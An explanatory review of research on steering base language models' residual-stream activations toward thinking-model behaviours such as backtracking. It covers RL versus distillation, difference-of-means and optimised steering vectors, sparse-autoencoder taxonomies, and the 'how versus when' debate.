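# Steering a base model's activations to make it reason like a thinking model

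## Base models, thinking models and steering vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It has not yet been trained to chat or to reason through problems. A thinking model is a base model that has been trained further and writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME) rose from 15.6% to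 77.9% during this further training.

One way to find out what a thinking model's training changed is to leave the base model's weights alone and push its internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. If the base model then solves problems it used to get wrong, it probably already had much of what it needed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used this method to close roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between base and thinking models when the thinking models were made by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were made by distillation.

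### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In reinforcement learning (RL) nobody shows the model a worked solution. The developers collect questions whose answers a program can check, let the model attempt each question several times, and adjust the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero like this straight from a base model, with 16 attempts per question. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

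A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts with positive scores and lowers it for the rest. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. (R1-Zero's real reward had a second part, for putting the reasoning between the required tags, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

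The RL-trained models in the 76% figure come from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a family of models directly from the open Qwen2.5 base models, with no supervised stage. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Training used about 129,000 questions, and the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt. Hu and colleagues also filtered out questions with a pass rate of zero, which makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a question the model never solves gives training no success to reinforce.

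Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger thinking model, the teacher. The teacher writes out solutions, and supervised training makes each token of that text more probable for the student, whether or not the student would ever have written it. According to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's training set for distillation held about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning samples. To get the reasoning samples, the company's researchers drew several responses per prompt from a partly trained version of R1 and kept the correct ones. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. The students, called R1-Distill, include Qwen2.5-based models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama-based model with 8 billion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek found these students did better than small models it had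 tried to train directly with RL.

Some models combine supervised training and RL. R1 alternated between the two, while QwQ-32B, a thinking model from the Qwen team, had supervised training on reasoning first and RL afterwards. Venhoff and colleagues compare Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the training varies while the base model stays fixed.

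RL reinforces text that the model itself generated, while distillation can teach the student kinds of reasoning it would never have produced. This gives some reason to expect that RL leaves the model's underlying skills mostly unchanged. That expectation could be wrong, because thousands of small updates can add up to a large change in the model.

### The residual stream and the steering update

At each token position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list has 1,536 entries. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the list into next-token probabilities. An activation is the contents of the list at a given layer and position. It can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with 1,536 axes.

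Since the layers work by addition, an experimenter can add something too:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers then process h' in place of h. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The vector can stay the same across positions and problems, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that its effect on the next token depends on what h already contains. The paper also multiplies α by the length of h to keep the push proportional to the activation. Other groups do not, and values of α from different papers are generally not comparable.

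Where does v come from? Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, one expressing a property such as love and the other its opposite, and subtracted the second prompt's activation from the first's. With many examples one can average before subtracting, which gives the difference of means. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this version:

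v = (mean activation where the behaviour occurs) − (mean activation over the whole dataset)

In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and we record six activations. At two of them, (3, 2) and (5, 4), the model is about to backtrack, meaning that it drops its current line of reasoning and tries another, often with the word "Wait". At the other four, (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 3), it carries on as before. The backtracking activations average (4, 3) and all six average (2, 2), so subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 1). Steering the activation h = (1, 3) with α = 0.5 gives (2, 3.5). Steering it with α = −1 gives (−1, 2), which should make backtracking less likely.

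We could instead subtract the mean of just the four activations without backtracking, which is (1, 1.5). This gives (3, 1.5), which has the same direction as before but is one and a half times as long. In general, if a fraction p of the activations show the behaviour, subtracting the overall mean gives (1 − p) times the vector we get by subtracting the mean of the rest. The choice therefore affects only the length, which researchers usually set separately. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) rescaled every vector to match the size of the mean activation at its layer.

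### Correlation, cause and optimised vectors

A difference of means captures everything that separates the two groups on average, including things that don't influence the behaviour. Suppose, in the example, that the first number only tracks how far the model has got into the solution, that backtracking tends to come late, and that the later layers use only the second number when they score the word "Wait". The first number then separates the six activations perfectly (3 and 5 against 2 or less), while the second does not, but adding to the first number would never produce a "Wait". The vector (2, 1) works only because of the 1, and the 2 may disturb something else.

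The way to tell is to intervene and look at the output. Trying every vector at every layer is expensive, so Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first used a cheap approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the candidate vector by the gradient of some output measure with respect to the activation:

estimated effect ≈ v · (∂L/∂h)

If L is the score for "Wait" in the example, the gradient is (0, 1). The estimate is then 1 for the vector (2, 1) and 0 for the vector (2, 0), both correct. In the actual study, the researchers instead measured the change in the whole next-token distribution. They chose layers with high estimates, leaving out early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens. They then checked the vectors by steering on 50 unseen tasks.

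Even a causal effect found in one model may be absent in a closely related one. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a base model that triggers backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model.

Instead of averaging and then testing, one can search for a vector that has the desired effect. The experimenter freezes all the weights, starts from some initial v, and measures how badly the steered model predicts a chosen target token:

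L(v) = −average of log p(target token | text so far, steered with αv)

The gradient of L with respect to v gives the small change in v that would most increase the probability of the target. The experimenter changes v a little in that direction and repeats until the loss stops falling. This is gradient descent, the same method that trains the network, but here it adjusts only v and leaves the network's billions of weights unchanged. If "Wait" is the target in the two-number example, the gradient's first component is zero, so a search that starts from zero leaves the bystander at zero and arrives at (0, c) for some positive c.

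Venhoff and colleagues (2026) optimised their vectors like this for their hybrid system, in which a base model writes the text while a thinking model decides where and how to steer it. Their method for sorting reasoning steps into kinds finds the directions that explain the most variation in the activations, and such directions need not be causal. But the target tokens came from the thinking model's solutions, so the training fits the vectors to that model's output. This makes it harder to tell how much of a vector's effect was already available in the base model. A plain difference of means is weaker but less open to this worry.

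### Gap recovered

To put a number on how far steering takes a base model, researchers compare three accuracies on the same test:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

The share is 0% if steering doesn't change the base model's performance and 100% if the hybrid matches the thinking model. It is negative if steering makes performance worse, and above 100% if the hybrid outperforms the thinking model.

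The share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers depends on the base model's score, even when the hybrid solves the same number of problems. Suppose the thinking model scores 80% and the hybrid 70%. If the base model scores 40%, the hybrid recovers 30 of 40 points, or 75%. If the base model scores 60%, the hybrid recovers 10 of 20 points, or 50%. If the base model scores 20%, the hybrid recovers 50 of 60 points, or about 83%.

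So whenever the hybrid scores below the thinking model, a low base score inflates the share of the gap it recovers. This matters in practice because base models are sensitive to how they are prompted. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples. A base model may therefore lose points on problems it could have solved, and a steering vector that only cleaned up the output would then seem to recover reasoning. The three raw accuracies are useful alongside the share.

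A small gap between the two models' scores also makes the recovered percentage noisier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same formula the "recovery rate" and applies it to an experiment that uses tokens from an RL-trained model instead of steering. On 120 competition problems, the base model scored 10.00%, the RL-trained model 19.32% and the combination 18.44%, a recovery rate of 90.5%. Because the gap is only 9.32 points, each point of accuracy changes the recovery rate by almost 11 points, and the rate's 95% confidence interval runs from 77.0% to 108.6%.

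### "How" or "when"

Thinking models go back over their work, test intermediate results and change approach far more often than base models do. Training may have taught them to carry out steps that their base models could not, which is the "how" answer. Or the base models could already carry out these steps but rarely did so at a useful moment, and training supplied the timing, which is the "when" answer. The same wrong result can have either cause, just as a pupil may miss a mistake in a division because they never learned to check it by multiplying back or because they didn't think to.

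Steering is relevant here because a vector of 1,536 numbers has little room for a method of solving equations. If adding a few such vectors at the right moments lets a base model solve equations, most of the method presumably comes from the base model's own weights.

The early reports on R1 leaned towards the view that RL teaches a model how to reason. Guo and colleagues hypothesised that unrestricted RL would encourage new reasoning capabilities to emerge, and they described self-checking and reflection as developing during training, with a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait". But they also said in the same article that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, so they didn't attribute reasoning entirely to RL.

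Yue and colleagues put the opposing case in April 2025. They gave base models and their RL-trained counterparts many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation can bring in new patterns from the teacher. A few months later, Ward and colleagues argued from activations that training a model to reason repurposes representations the base model already has. Their thinking model was distilled, so even in the early work "when" and "how" do not correspond exactly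 to RL and distillation.

Zhang and colleagues still described the question as open in October 2026. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL mostly improves selection on problems where the base model already succeeds, but may bring out new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence. If that is right, the answer depends on the test's difficulty as well as the training, and recovering much of the gap on easy problems would not settle what happens on hard ones.

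## Directions for backtracking, uncertainty and verification inside thinking models

Steering a base model towards backtracking requires a direction to steer along, and researchers first looked for one in models that already backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) read 100 reasoning chains from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and listed six behaviours: restating the task, deducing, recalling outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. GPT-4o then split each reasoning chain into pieces and labelled each piece by behaviour. In a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, it labelled a sentence beginning "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings" as testing an example, and one beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to" as backtracking.

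On 100 tasks, five R1-Distill models wrote 27.6 sentences on average and five comparison models wrote 14.4. The distilled models devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking, uncertainty and, to a lesser extent, examples, and a smaller share to recalling knowledge. Restating and deducing took up similar shares in both groups. The comparison models were mostly chat models, so these results don't exactly measure the difference between a base model and a thinking model.

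### Steering by labelled behaviour

For the steering experiments, three R1-Distill models solved 500 tasks written by another language model, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each labelled piece (up to ten tokens) and included the token just before it, because the model predicts the first word of the new behaviour there. They then subtracted the overall mean to get one vector per behaviour. They left out restating and deducing, which any language model does, and kept the other four behaviours.

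Attribution patching identified layer 12 of 32 as the best layer for all four vectors in the Llama-based model, layers 15 to 18 of 28 in the small Qwen-based model, and layers 24 to 29 of 48 in the larger one. The same group later optimised category vectors for base models and placed them at about 37% of the model's depth, citing this study. That depth fits the Llama-based model, but the best layers in the Qwen-based models were at or beyond the halfway point, and eight of the nine base models in the later study are Qwen models.

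The researchers then added or subtracted each vector on 50 unseen tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the new reasoning chains. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing raised the share of tokens with those labels, and subtracting them lowered it. When asked for the probability of drawing two hearts, a model with the knowledge vector added began by listing the suits of the deck and the number of cards in each. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately, which makes sense if a model tends to express uncertainty before it backtracks.

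This is good evidence that the vectors control how the reasoning reads. It is harder to tell whether they control the reasoning itself, because the experiments measured the share of labelled tokens rather than the share of correct answers. GPT-4o also supplied the labels used both to define the vectors and to score them. If it labelled every "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only made the model write "Wait" would still score well. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours and sometimes labelled ones that weren't there. All three models were distilled, and they left open whether RL-trained models would behave the same way.

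### Sorting sentences with a sparse autoencoder

A handmade list can miss kinds of reasoning that nobody thought to look for. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore used an algorithm to group reasoning sentences and named the groups afterwards. They did this for nine thinking models: four RL-trained, four distilled, and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. They used 430,122 sentences of reasoning on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get a single vector x.

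A sparse autoencoder then learned to rebuild x from a few components:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The matrix W_enc turns x into n scores, one per component. TopK keeps the k largest scores (here k = 3) and sets the others to zero. Each component has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The output x̂ is the sum of the three kept components' directions, each weighted by its score, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to bring x̂ close to x.

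For example, with n = 5, a sentence might get the scores (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.0, 2.2). TopK turns these into (0, 3.1, 0, 1.0, 2.2), and the sentence goes into category 2 because its second component is the largest.

The researchers tried values of n from 5 to 50, whereas sparse autoencoders for language models often have tens of thousands of components. With so few components, the network can't have one for every topic or phrase, and must use them for the differences that account for most of the variation between sentences. The loss doesn't require those differences to be kinds of reasoning, so the categories needed checking.

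OpenAI's o4-mini named each category after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category. Typical names were "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied three scores:

- **Consistency:** how accurately it could tell, from the name and description alone, which sentences belonged to a category.
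- **Completeness:** how well it thought each sentence fitted the category it had landed in, from 0 to 10.
- **Independence:** the share of category pairs that it judged to be less than half similar.

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the three scores for 60 configurations per model (six layers and ten values of n). The average rose with the number of categories, but adding more beyond 10 to 20 raised it little. The taxonomies they selected have between 5 and 15 categories.

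Venhoff and colleagues rescaled each score within each model before averaging, so that the model's worst configuration got 0 and its best got 1. That is fine for choosing a configuration, but it removes the information needed to compare models. They still cite these scores as evidence that the RL-trained and distilled models have taxonomies of similar quality, and they rely on this when they attribute the distilled models' low recovery to the category vectors. The unscaled scores would be a better basis for comparing the taxonomies.

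To test whether the categories depend on the random numbers that training starts from, the researchers trained the 15-component autoencoder five times for one RL-trained model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. They paired the components of every two runs one to one and counted a pair as matched if the cosine similarity of the two directions exceeded 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). On average, 93.3% of pairs matched, or 14 of 15, with individual comparisons between 80% and 100%. For large sparse autoencoders, the figure is about 30%.

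However, a cosine above 0.7 between two runs is an easy test to pass if the 15 directions within each run are nearly parallel. Venhoff and colleagues had first planned to measure the components' independence by the angles between their directions, but gave up because the cosine similarities within a single autoencoder were consistently close to 1. The match rate would be more informative if it were compared with the rate for deliberately mismatched pairs.

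The human check gives more support for the names. One annotator named the same model's 15 categories from the raw sentences, without seeing o4-mini's names. Eight of the annotator's names fully matched o4-mini's, six partly matched and one didn't match at all. Where the names differed, the annotator tended to name the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") and o4-mini the reasoning step ("Applying Known Formulas"). Both descriptions fit the same sentences, so some categories may be partly about topic.

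Human agreement with GPT-4.1-mini's grades was weaker, between 0.45 and 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, though it rose to 0.80 or more for well-defined categories. Because the elbow depends on grades that people only moderately agree with, its exact position is not very reliable.

### The state just before "Wait"

The taxonomy describes sentences that the model has already written. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the last token before a "wait", when the model could still continue differently. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models together, in this case R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. The crosscoder has 32,768 components.

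To find the components that matter for "wait", they estimated how far the word's probability would fall if they switched off component j:

m_j = P(wait) − P(wait, with component j set to zero)

Doing this separately for every component would take 32,768 extra runs per text, so they approximated it with a gradient, as in attribution patching. They kept the 50 components that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

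The promoting components were mainly active on words like "Wait" and "But". Adding one of them often made the model write "WaitWait..." and little else, while subtracting it made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these components simply help produce those tokens. The suppressing components had more varied effects. On a prompt asking for three primes that add up to 100, adding different ones made the model return to its first approach, recall loosely related facts or say it was uncertain. Some of the steered text was barely coherent and kept repeating "I don't know", which looks more like words of doubt than a useful reassessment.

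They also measured accuracy on 100 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500 where the unsteered model had written "wait". The unsteered model solved 81 of them. When the first 100 tokens were steered with one component at a time, the model solved 84, 81 and 79 with three suppressing components and 61 with a promoting one. Differences of two or three problems are well within chance. All four components lengthened the responses, by a median of 21% to 45%, but none clearly improved accuracy.

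Other groups have found similar components. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), Baek and Tegmark report crosscoder components for self-reflection and for verifying calculations. They also use directions found only in the distilled models to steer those models towards overthinking or towards more incisive reasoning. The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full R1, whose training included RL. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes components for backtracking in that model, so such components also occur outside small distilled models.

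### Reasoning or reasoning words?

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used vocabulary to pick out components. They compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used much more often and that suggest hesitation or reflection. They then scored each of the 65,536 components of a sparse autoencoder trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

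score = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the component responds to the ten words, so H is 0 for a component that responds to only one of them. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring components by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

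Adding these components to the model's activations had mixed effects on accuracy. In a first test on MATH-500, nine of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or not at all, and eight lowered it by up to four points. Galichin and colleagues then ran more thorough tests on the nine best and one that shortened the responses. The largest gains were from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, from 93.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500, and from 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

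AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is four problems. The MATH-500 gain is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers selected the components using that benchmark. The component with the large AIME gain made responses slightly shorter, so longer thinking cannot explain the gain.

A component chosen for its activity around certain words may respond only to those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on several autoencoders, including the one Galichin and colleagues trained. They picked the 100 components that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each component into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the reasoning dataset, 59% or 77% of the components became significantly more active. Counting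 only large effects, the figures were 25% and 46%.

Ma and colleagues took 20 of the remaining components from each of two datasets and had another language model look for counterexamples, such as text without reasoning that activated the component, or paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate it. They judged none of the 40 to be genuine reasoning components.

They also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour words. Many of these networks minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the total strength of the components. If the directions are perpendicular, the penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning is equally strong overall but spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 on each. If λ/2 is 0.2, the word keeps a strength of 0.8 and the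 other 100 strengths become zero.

I think this means that the text a single component responds to is not enough to safely label it "backtracking". Thinking models may still represent backtracking internally, and Ma and colleagues say that such information could be spread over many components. They also selected their own candidate components, which may not include the 46 that Galichin and colleagues checked by hand.

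### Behaviours that do not come back

Another problem with building vectors from labelled text is that one word can mark different behaviours. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between a "wait" before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is usually reconsidering or extending its reasoning, and a "wait" after the jump, when it is usually double-checking. Averaging over every "wait" therefore mixes backtracking with verification. Even when the label is right, the behaviour may have been partly accidental.

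Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 100 problems and used keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively" to flag 541 paragraphs as reflection or a change of approach. They then cut the text off at the start of each flagged paragraph and had the model continue from there ten times.

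The behaviour never returned at 292 of the 541 boundaries (54%). Only 36 boundaries met the criterion for stability, which was that the behaviour returned in at least eight of the ten runs. The other 93.3% were unstable, though the behaviour occasionally returned at some of them. Averaged over all 541 boundaries, the behaviour returned in 16.7% of runs.

To work out the effect on a steering vector, Zhuang and colleagues model the activation at boundary b as

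h_b = z_b δ + μ_b + ε_b

Here δ is the direction of the behaviour, z_b is 1 if the model is committed to it and 0 if not, μ_b depends on the problem and the stage of the solution, and ε_b is noise. If the μ terms cancel, subtracting the average activation of ordinary paragraphs leaves 0.167δ on average, a sixth of the full signal. Rescaling the vector to its usual length doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise as well.

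Suppose δ is (1, 0) and averaging over all 541 boundaries leaves noise of 0.1 in the second number. The vector is then (0.167, 0.1), which points 31 degrees away from δ. The 36 stable boundaries have an average reproduction rate of about 0.9, but averaging over fewer examples increases the noise by a factor of √(541/36) ≈ 3.9. The filtered vector is therefore (0.9, 0.39), which points 23 degrees away from δ. Filtering helps in this example, but it reduces the error by only 8 degrees even though the signal grows 5.4-fold. A stricter filter could increase the error by leaving too few examples.

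The experiments show the same trade-off. Zhuang and colleagues subtracted each vector to make the model reflect less as it solved the MATH-500 problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| All 541 boundaries | 42.6% |
| Random subsets of 36 boundaries (average of five) | 42.5% |
| All boundaries, weighted by reproduction rate | 44.8% |
| The 36 stable boundaries | 49.6% |
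| The 36 stable boundaries, with question-specific directions removed | 50.4% |

Random subsets of the same size gave no improvement, so the gain comes from which boundaries the filter keeps. Raising the threshold from eight runs in ten to nine in ten lowered accuracy again.

These results show control over the model's behavior, but not that it reasons better. Without steering, the model scored 60.8% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so at the shorter limit it probably ran out of tokens on many problems, and a vector that reduces reflection helps it finish. At the longer limit, the final vector raised accuracy to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for the unfiltered one, and cut the average response from 1,547 words to 1,008.

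Some of this probably carries over to the vectors that Venhoff and colleagues built in 2025, but the 93.3% figure itself does not. They had GPT-4o read the passages instead of matching keywords, and they averaged activations over the tokens of the behaviour as well as the token before it. Once a model has written that it will try another approach, it is backtracking, even if that was unlikely a moment earlier. The instability therefore mostly affects the activation just before the behaviour, which matters most for finding out what triggers it.

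In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to predict behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. Classifiers trained on activations from all stages of a response predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Those trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, were clearly worse at predicting it in advance. If reasoning steps work the same way, the direction that best detects backtracking may not be the best one for causing it.

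### Are the directions new?

The steering experiments so far don't show where the directions came from. Galichin and colleagues investigated this by training a sparse autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continuing its training with the thinking model and reasoning text, introduced one at a time. They counted one of their 46 components as present if the autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None were present at the start, and only 4% were present after further training on the base model with reasoning text. After training with both the thinking model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which was introduced first. They concluded that most of these components emerge only through reasoning training.

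But the method missed at least 40% of the components even in the thinking model where the researchers had originally found them, so a component's absence from the base model's autoencoder is weak evidence that the base model lacks it. Galichin and colleagues note that a direction that only rotated during training would also count as missing. By contrast, Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the same two models and found that they shared many of the components that promote or suppress "wait", although they warn that this classification is imperfect.

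Both studies used a distilled model, and RL might not create new components even if distillation does. A more direct test is to compute a vector from the base model's activations and add it to the thinking model, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking.

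## A backtracking direction taken from the base model

Ward and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the thinking model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning from R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning text, computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations, and steered each model with each vector. The base model's vector made the thinking model backtrack about as much as the thinking model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

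### Building the vectors

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 problems in ten categories. The thinking model solved them, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the solutions through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. The base model didn't write this text, but a network produces activations for every token it reads.

Each vector is a difference of means, taken some way ahead of the behaviour:

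v = (mean activation 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking starts) − (mean activation at comparable positions across the whole dataset)

This window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. For example, if the model writes "So the total area of the triangle must be larger than the square. Wait", and each word and the full stop is one token, the window covers "the total area of the triangle".

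The offset matters because an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. An average over the backtracking sentence would include activations from after the network has read "Wait", so the vector would partly encode the word. Finding such a vector in the base model would mean little, because any language model can represent having just read "Wait". Activations from ten tokens earlier avoid this problem because that "Wait" is not yet in the text. Like any difference of means, the vector can still pick up features that accompany backtracking without causing it, such as the statement of a result, so it needs a steering test.

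Ward and colleagues chose the window by steering the thinking model with its own vectors, taken from many windows. The window from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence worked best, better than no offset, so they used it for the base model too. Of all 32 layers they tried, both kinds of vector worked best around layer 10. A post by Ward, Lin and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong gives slightly different details: a five-token window starting 12 tokens before the backtracking sentence, and solutions written by R1 itself.

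### Two vectors and two models

| Source of the vector | Thinking model, steered | Base model, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Backtracks much more | No backtracking |
| Thinking model | Backtracks much more | No backtracking |

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is an angle of 42 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some of the similarity is expected, because the thinking model started as a copy of the base model and both processed the same tokens at the same positions. Even the parts of the vectors unrelated to backtracking should therefore be similar.

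The steering result is more informative, because vectors taken from one model don't always work in a related one. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar took a direction that controls cognitive biases in a chat model and added it to a distilled model of the same architecture, where it did not work cleanly. One of their pairs was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors optimised to improve reasoning in one model often keep part of their benefit in a closely matched one.

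### Counting "wait" and "hmm"

"Backtracks much more" rests on a simple measure:

b = (number of words that are "wait" or "hmm") / (number of words in the reasoning)

Ward and colleagues checked how well the word "wait" identifies backtracking by comparing it with GPT-4o's labels for the thinking model's sentences at several steering strengths.

| Steering strength | Share of "wait" sentences that GPT-4o labelled backtracking | Share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contained "wait" |
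|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

As the steering gets stronger, GPT-4o accepts a smaller share of the "wait" sentences as backtracking, so some of the extra ones probably don't actually backtrack. The number of backtracking sentences GPT-4o finds equals the number of "wait" sentences times the first percentage in the table, divided by the second. If steering at strength 12 produced ten times as many "wait" sentences, GPT-4o would find about 7.8 times as many backtracking sentences. Counting "wait" sentences therefore exaggerates the effect, but most of it remains after this correction.

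Part of the mismatch arises because GPT-4o labelled some backtracking as uncertainty. When the researchers themselves read the sentences flagged by the keyword, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking.

Counting "wait" and "hmm" is less suited to the base model, which may use different words when it backtracks. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched for a longer list of phrases in Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH500 problems. They found unprompted reflection in about 0.6% of cases, often in different words from those a thinking model uses. In their example, the model introduces a step with "Reconsider the relationship", which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss. The evidence that the vectors have no effect on the base model is therefore weaker than the evidence that they affect the thinking model.

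### Controls

The backtracking vector derived from the base model made the thinking model write "Wait" far more often than five other interventions did. Ward and colleagues ran this comparison to check whether any disturbance to the thinking model's activations would have the same effect. Three of the interventions added the overall mean activation, random noise, or a multiple of the activation itself, which lengthens it without changing its direction. The other two steered with vectors for different behaviours, deducing and setting up the problem.

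The researchers noticed that noise also made the model more inclined to backtrack, while the text stayed coherent. In their post they call this effect small compared with the vector's, and they left explaining it for future work.

The noise is unlikely to work by pointing along the backtracking direction by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. The noise may instead cause small errors that the model then detects, or lower the model's confidence in what it has written. If the first explanation is right, the extra "Wait"s should tend to follow mistakes, which someone could check by reading the outputs.

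The controls do not include a vector for expressing uncertainty, the behaviour most similar to backtracking. The vectors for these two behaviours overlapped in the 2025 study of labelled behaviours, so an uncertainty vector might have done nearly as well here. It would have been a stricter control than a deduction vector.

### Does the vector just promote the word?

At the end of the network, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token. Each token t has its own row w_t in this matrix, and its score is the dot product of w_t with the residual stream. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping all the layers in between. Ward and colleagues averaged the result over the backtracking tokens:

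s(v) = average of w_t · v over all tokens t containing "wait" or "but"

A clearly positive s would mean that the vector directly raises the scores of these words. For the base-derived vectors from early and middle layers, s was not significantly positive, so the layer-10 vector must act through the layers after it. Some vectors from later layers promoted the words directly, but they steered less well.

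Taken literally, "all tokens containing 'but'" includes pieces of unrelated words such as "button". Averaging over them makes the test a little less sensitive and could hide a small rise for "Wait", though the score did detect the effect in the later-layer vectors.

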